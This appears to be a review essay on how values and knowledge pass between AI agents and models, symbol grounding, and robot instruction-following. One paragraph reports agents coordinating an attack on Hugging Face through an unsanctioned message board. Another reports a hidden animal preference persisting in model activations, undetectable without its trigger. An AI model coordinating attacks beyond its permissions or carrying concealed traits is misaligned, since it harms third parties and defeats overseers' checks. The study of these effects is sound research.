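Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed agents over repeated conversations. They created 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each character had a background, a way of speaking and a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Language models played the characters in about 4,000 discussions on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each discussion, a summary went into the character's memory.

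Only 2% to 7% of the characters drifted from their values, depending on the model, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. The resulting population differed considerably from the people in the survey. Moderate characters tended to shift towards traditional and survival values, and some rare combinations became far too common. An experimenter who measured only drift would have concluded that the simulated society was stable and missed these differences.

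The low drift is also consistent with the high susceptibility in ValueFlow. Atif's characters talked to one partner at a time and had instructions to consider whether they wanted to win that partner over, whereas Liu's agents read several answers that leaned the same way. The number of agents that held firm also made a large difference in the convention experiments described earlier.

Agents can also act together without anyone planning it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, many OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear how far the messages gave agents a new goal, since similar models facing the same test may have had the same goal before reading them.

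### What builds up and what fades over generations

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues reproduced the ratchet effect, in which improvements build up over generations, with reinforcement learning agents. In one version, agents keep what they learn in memory while their networks stay fixed. Each agent can watch a member of the previous generation for part of the time and explores alone for the rest, then serves as an example to the next generation. In another version, each generation trains a new network alongside its predecessor. Later generations did better than a single agent with as much experience as the whole chain, provided that training balanced copying with independent exploration.

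These agents copied a way of earning reward, and the reward gave each generation a reason to improve on it. The players described earlier, who passed advice down a chain of ten, had a similar check because they could win or lose their game. A hidden preference for owls has no such support because it only helps a student predict its teacher's numbers, so one would expect it to fade.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found that a trait passed from model to model does fade, but slowly. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5 on 90 examples until it named owls in all of its test answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers generated by the first, another on numbers generated by the second, and so on for ten generations. Only the first model's training examples mentioned owls.

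Across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. From one generation of students to the next, the share shrank by about a tenth of its value on average, and by less in later generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the share reaches zero or levels off.

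The three chains aren't typical, because the researchers chose two of the starting models because they produced many usable number sequences. In another chain, the starting model answered mostly in words, so the filter removed almost everything and the preference didn't pass. Vo and colleagues also describe experiments by Roe and colleagues in which the training text openly displayed the trait. The seven traits tested usually faded or held steady over the generations. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the quality of the writing fell.

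As in Nief's experiments, the preference depended on the opening instruction. Without it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the same general direction as those of the original models that preferred owls. Vo and colleagues calculated the difference in activations between each tenth-generation student and the untrained model, then added it to the untrained model's activations. With the largest addition, the untrained model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the opening instruction.

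A developer who tested one of these students without the instruction would therefore find no sign of the preference, even though part of it was still there. Nobody has tested whether a model that never mentions owls under any instruction could still pass the preference on to its own students.

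## Grounding transmitted knowledge in embodied experience

A model can learn to name the owl as its favourite animal from training on numbers alone. Whether its word "owl" is connected to real owls is a question of grounding, the link between symbols or copied behaviour and the things, actions and consequences they are about. Grounding matters for any learner that gets its knowledge from others. A robot that can state that eggs are fragile may still crush one, and without some contact with eggs it can't find out whether its teacher was wrong about them.

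### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. She looks up one unfamiliar sign, finds several more, looks those up too, and never reaches a meaning. If she already speaks another language, the task is hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists have read forgotten scripts by relying on their own languages and their experience of the world. If Chinese would be her first language, Harnad thinks she can't succeed, and he argues that a purely symbolic AI program is in the same position:

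1. A symbol system combines symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes.
2. The shapes are arbitrary, so nothing about the word "horse" resembles a horse.
3. Following the rules therefore leads from symbols only to other symbols.
4. People can interpret the results, but the meaning then comes from them, as it does when they read a book.

A system's symbols can mean something to the system itself only if some of them connect to something other than symbols. Attaching a camera isn't enough, because the system still has to pick out the horses in the images, which is most of the problem. Harnad proposed that a system first keep copies of the patterns that objects cast on its senses, which lets it tell two horses apart. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Other words can then be learned from descriptions,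 so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a sentence describing it as a striped horse.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker wants to convey with it.
2. What speakers want to convey is about something outside language, such as a window they would like open.
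3. A language model trains only on the expressions.
4. Nobody can learn how two things are related from examples of only one of them.

It follows that such a model can't learn meaning. To illustrate, they describe two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it can't help.

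Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers about things like coconut catapults, so a good enough octopus might never be detected. This counts against the prediction that a system without meaning would eventually fail in conversation, but it doesn't refute the argument itself. One could still hold that the octopus's messages mean something only to the person reading them.

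The third premise is also less true than it was. Many current models train on images as well as text, and they practise on tasks such as programming. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which nobody can observe by reading code alone. A model that runs the programs it writes and receives the results has examples of both the inputs and the outputs.

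### "Red", "fragile", "careful" and "rude"

People use the word "grounding" for several different links. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, two of which connect words only to other words or to a store of facts, and so never leave the dictionary. A learner that has to act among people needs links to perception, to action, to the way other speakers use the word, and to consequences that matter to somebody. How much each link contributes depends on the word:

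| | Perception | Action | Shared use | Consequences that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Tells a ripe tomato from a green one | Adds little | Settles where red ends and orange begins | Add little |
| **Fragile** | Gives hints, since thin glass looks breakable | Shows how little force it takes to break something | Settles borderline cases | Give a reason to avoid breaking it |
| **Careful** | Shows slow, steady movement | Lets the learner adjust its grip and speed | Settles how much care people expect | Determine what to be careful about |
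| **Rude** | Shows an interruption or a turned back | Lets the learner try something and see how people react | Settles which acts count, which varies between groups | Explain why anyone minds |

A camera can supply much of the meaning of "red", though perception may not be essential even for colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. "Fragile" describes what would happen if someone dropped or squeezed a thing, which fits Oudeyer's remark, in Eppe and Oudeyer's interview, that many meanings relate what a body can do to the effects it can produce.

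Whether an action is "careful" depends on what somebody stands to lose. A robot that moves slowly is being careful if it is carrying a full cup of coffee, but not if it is carrying an empty cardboard box. To understand "rude", a learner also has to know what people are doing together. Interrupting a colleague is usually rude, but not if the building is on fire. Oudeyer makes the related point that language is a tool for reaching joint goals, so a learner has to relate words to other people as well as to objects.

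### Inheriting a word from other people

Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. They learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who have handled the material. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can be a link in such a chain. To show this, they apply two conditions that philosophers commonly use to explain how a state inside a brain or machine can be about something.

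The first condition is causal. The state has to carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire, and the system has to use that information. People's contact with the world shapes what they write, so a model that learns from their writing meets this condition indirectly. The second condition is historical. Selection or learning must have given the state a function it can fail to perform, because a state that can't be wrong doesn't represent anything. For instance, certain brain cells have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

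Predicting the next word doesn't obviously meet the second condition, because a prediction is correct if it matches the text, even when the text is false. But developers usually then train models on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters have instructions to prefer true ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives a model the function of producing true statements about the world, though they don't claim that the model understands them.

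They also argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Suppose a network learned to continue recordings, made by implants, of everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do. Its words would be richly linked to sights and movements, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does. Its states would therefore need the same causal history as a language model's to be about anything.

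The uranium example supports language models less than it seems to. Someone who has never encountered uranium has encountered metal, weight and illness, and can use those words to understand the new one. Harnad's theory allows for this, but it doesn't follow that a learner could inherit all of its words at once. The step from ratings to truth is also open to doubt. Raters can't check every answer, so training may reward answers that look true to them, and the model's function could then be to produce convincing answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a system can have a function and perform it badly, but that wouldn't settle which function it has.

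Even if they are right, being able to refer to an object doesn't give a model the skill to handle it. A model's word "egg" may refer to eggs in the full philosophical sense, and the model may still be unable to grip one with the right force.

### What models can recover from text

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests treating part of this dispute as empirical. If ungrounded models represent concepts no differently from grounded systems, there is little reason to insist on grounding. Xu and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing how people and models rate about 4,400 words. Some questions had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others concerned the senses and the body, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

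They then checked whether each model resembled individual people as closely as people resemble each other. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini:

| Type of feature | Comparisons in which the model was not detectably less similar |
|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

The models also trained on images came closer to people than the text-only models did on features related to vision, and on some connected ones such as touch. The two groups of models differed in other ways too, but the improvement was concentrated in features related to vision, as one would expect if the images were responsible. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take the study as support for the view that people build concepts from both experience and language.

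A later experiment makes the ratings harder to interpret. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings and gave it no new images, sounds or movements. The similarity between the model's arrangement of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved the model's ratings of movement.

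This could mean that text already contains much of the information and the model needed only a little help to use it. It could also mean that the ratings are a poor measure of grounding, since a model can learn that flowers score high on smell without smelling anything. The gain depended heavily on the format of the training data, as the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings.

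Abstract words such as "careful" and "rude" may be a harder test, because no object shows what they mean. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for nearly 300 abstract nouns, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. The models listed more associated words than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. The researchers also measured how closely the kinds of property each model listed for each word matched those people listed. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on images.

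The people in that experiment responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment with a different word list gave almost the same result. When the researchers instead asked models to rate words directly on features such as emotion, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do unless someone asks. That could be a serious weakness in a robot that handles other people's belongings, because nobody will ask it before every movement how the owner would feel about a broken cup.

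### From an instruction to a movement

SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, was an early way to tie a language model's words to a robot's abilities. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short name such as "find a sponge". The language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step. A value function, learned from the robot's own attempts, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed in the current situation. The robot multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process.

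Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives "find a vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. There is no vacuum cleaner in the room, so that skill has a success rate of 0, while finding the sponge succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying each score by its success rate gives 0 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge. This links the language model's words to actions, but only through a list of skill names that people wrote.

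Vision-language-action models don't use the list. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on a network of about four billion adjustable numbers that had already learned from images and text. The system converts the camera images and the instruction into small units called tokens, and the network relates them all to each other. A second, smaller network uses the results to generate a short sequence of arm movements.

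In principle, this can link "red" to both sight and movement, because the arm moves to the red cup in the recordings whose instruction contains the word. But the network may not use the word if the scene alone predicts the movement, as with the robots that cleared away dishes against their users' instructions.

### Robots that ignore the words

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this by removing the instructions from a set of simulated household tasks on which three well-known robot models had trained. With both images and instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of attempts. Without instructions, it still succeeded in 51.7%, and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.1%. The models must have relied on the scene to select a task. In the one group of tasks where the same scene was used for several goals, π0.5's success rate without instructions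 fell to 10.2%.

Next, the researchers kept the familiar scenes but asked for a different task that was possible there. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the old task in 60.9%. Lack of skill can't be the main reason for the failures, since the robot usually completed the old task instead. In one group of scenes, removing the object involved in the old task while keeping the same instructions doubled the three models' average success rate from 20% to 40%.

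*LangForce* (2026) describes a similar result for a model that never received instructions, even in training. The model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot understands instructions. *LA4VLA* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which keeps an instruction such as "lower the object" but removes the image or replaces it with one that suggests a different movement. If the arm's direction changes with the image, the robot is probably following the image rather than the instruction.

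Fang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that doesn't require retraining the robot model. The computer works out one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*(without) + ω × (*a*(with) − *a*(without))

Suppose that without words the arm would move 10 cm to the left, towards the usual cup, and that an instruction to take another cup reduces this to only 6 cm. The words have shifted the movement 4 cm to the right. Setting ω = 3 triples this shift to 12 cm, so the arm moves 2 cm to the right of where it started. The method can only amplify an existing response to words. When a separate network supplied the movement without words, the method raised π0.5's success rate on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, but the model still carried out the old task in 36.2% of attempts.

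Changing the training data deals with the cause. *CAST* (2025) added alternative instructions to recordings, so that the scene alone no longer determined what to do. When several objects were present and more than one action made sense, a standard model often wavered between them, while the model trained with the added instructions succeeded twice as often. The failures in Fang's test therefore show that a robot can appear to follow instructions for a long time before anyone gives it one it couldn't have guessed from the scene, not that robot models in general can't connect words to actions.

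### From watching to practising

A robot that correctly identifies the object named in an instruction may still fumble it. Videos of people show how to do a task successfully, but not what the robot should have done when its own gripper slipped. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way for a robot to use human video to correct its own failures.

They trained three networks on about a million samples of video in which people handle objects. One proposes movements, one predicts how the scene will look after a movement, and one estimates how close the scene is to success. To make human and robot data comparable, they described every action by the position and tilt of the wrist and how far the hand was closed. A robot then spent three hours trying out simple actions such as closing a drawer, and the second and third networks adjusted to its body and its mistakes.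 For each task, the robot also learned from 25 demonstrations by remote control. It then practised in two rounds of 20 attempts, and after each round the computer worked through the failures:

1. It takes a moment from a failed attempt and looks for a similar moment in a successful one.
2. It generates several alternative movements, each a blend of what suits the present scene and what suited the successful one.
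3. It predicts the result of each movement and estimates how promising that result is.
4. It replaces the movement that failed with the most promising alternative, and the robot trains on the corrected record.

Across seven tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink from a microwave, the success rate rose from 40% to 81%. In the microwave task, the first round of practice corrected a bad grasp. The robot then reached the step of putting the drink down but failed at it, and the second round corrected that.

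The researchers tested the imagined corrections by returning the robot to 30 moments of failure and carrying them out. The movement the networks ranked highest succeeded 19 times, a middle-ranked one 10 times, and the lowest-ranked one once. The predictions were clearly informative, though far from perfect.

Watching and practising both contributed. On the five tasks the researchers studied most closely, a robot trained on the human video and the demonstrations but given no practice succeeded 41% of the time. One that practised without learning from human video reached 52%, and one that did both reached 85%. Pretraining on a similar amount of data from remote-controlled robots gave only 61%, perhaps because the human videos covered more kinds of objects and homes. Each figure comes from 75 attempts, which is enough to make the large differences fairly reliable but not small ones.

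All 14 of the small errors that the researchers examined yielded usable corrections, but only 10 of 15 larger ones did, because the computer often found no similar success to draw on. In some cases the robot had changed the scene so much that nothing could have saved the attempt. The method rejected most of these cases but generated "corrections" for some of them anyway, which made up about 7% of all the corrections it trained on.

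During practice, people reset the scene and told the robot whether each attempt had succeeded, without correcting it. The robot worked out for itself how to get the socks into the drawer, but the idea that socks belong there came from people.

### Experience or human data

David Silver, a co-creator of AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn much more from practice and much less from people. They say that developers have already used most of the best human data, and that this data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, but that an agent's own experience keeps growing and becomes more informative as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement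 learning.

Silver and Sutton also object to how developers use human judgement. A rater usually scores an answer by how good it looks, before anyone has acted on it, so an agent can't learn of a good idea that the rater fails to appreciate. They want rewards to depend on what happens afterwards. A fitness agent could learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and an agent that suggests a cake recipe could learn from whether the user enjoyed the cake. They also argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning takes on its mistakes. One trained on the thought of an earlier age might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits.

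This case is strong where answers can be clearly checked, as in mathematics. But Colas and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn a culture's norms, values and customs in isolation. Even when experiment could in principle give the answer, a person may not live long enough to find it, or may die trying. Someone who eats a deadly mushroom can't use what they learn, but a community that remembers earlier deaths has knowledge its members could hardly get safely by themselves.

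The two sides partly agree. Silver and Sutton count conversations with people as experience and accept a small amount of human data as a starting point. Oudeyer stresses that human culture changes constantly, so an agent can't rely for long on a record of what people used to do. Chen's robots, a small example of the middle position, did much better with both sources than with either alone. The two sides still disagree about how much of an agent's knowledge should come from each source and, above all, about who or what decides that an outcome was good.

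### Correcting a value

Suppose someone tells a household robot that a certain spotted mushroom is safe to eat. If the claim is false, a laboratory can test the mushroom, or a guest who eats it will fall ill. Someone has to test the claim, which the game players who heeded a false warning about green squares didn't do, but the result doesn't depend on what the robot or its teachers believe.

Now suppose the robot learns its manners from a family that habitually talks over the grandmother. It learns to talk over her too, and to serve her last. Nothing breaks and nobody falls ill. The family is satisfied, and the grandmother stopped objecting long ago. If the robot learns from how smoothly each dinner goes, further practice will reinforce the habit of ignoring her instead of correcting it.

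The robot can correct part of this with facts. If the family talks over the grandmother because they believe she can't follow the conversation, the robot might notice that she can. That would remove their reason, though not necessarily the habit. The robot could also ask her in private what she would like, but she may have come to think that she doesn't deserve more. It could compare the family with others and find that some treat their grandmothers differently, but the comparison wouldn't show which family is right.

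The robot could also notice that the value conflicts with another it has learned, such as that everyone at the table deserves a hearing. People often change their minds this way, and it may be the closest thing to testing a value by experiment. But the robot must have learned the other value from someone too, and no experiment can determine which of the two it should give up.
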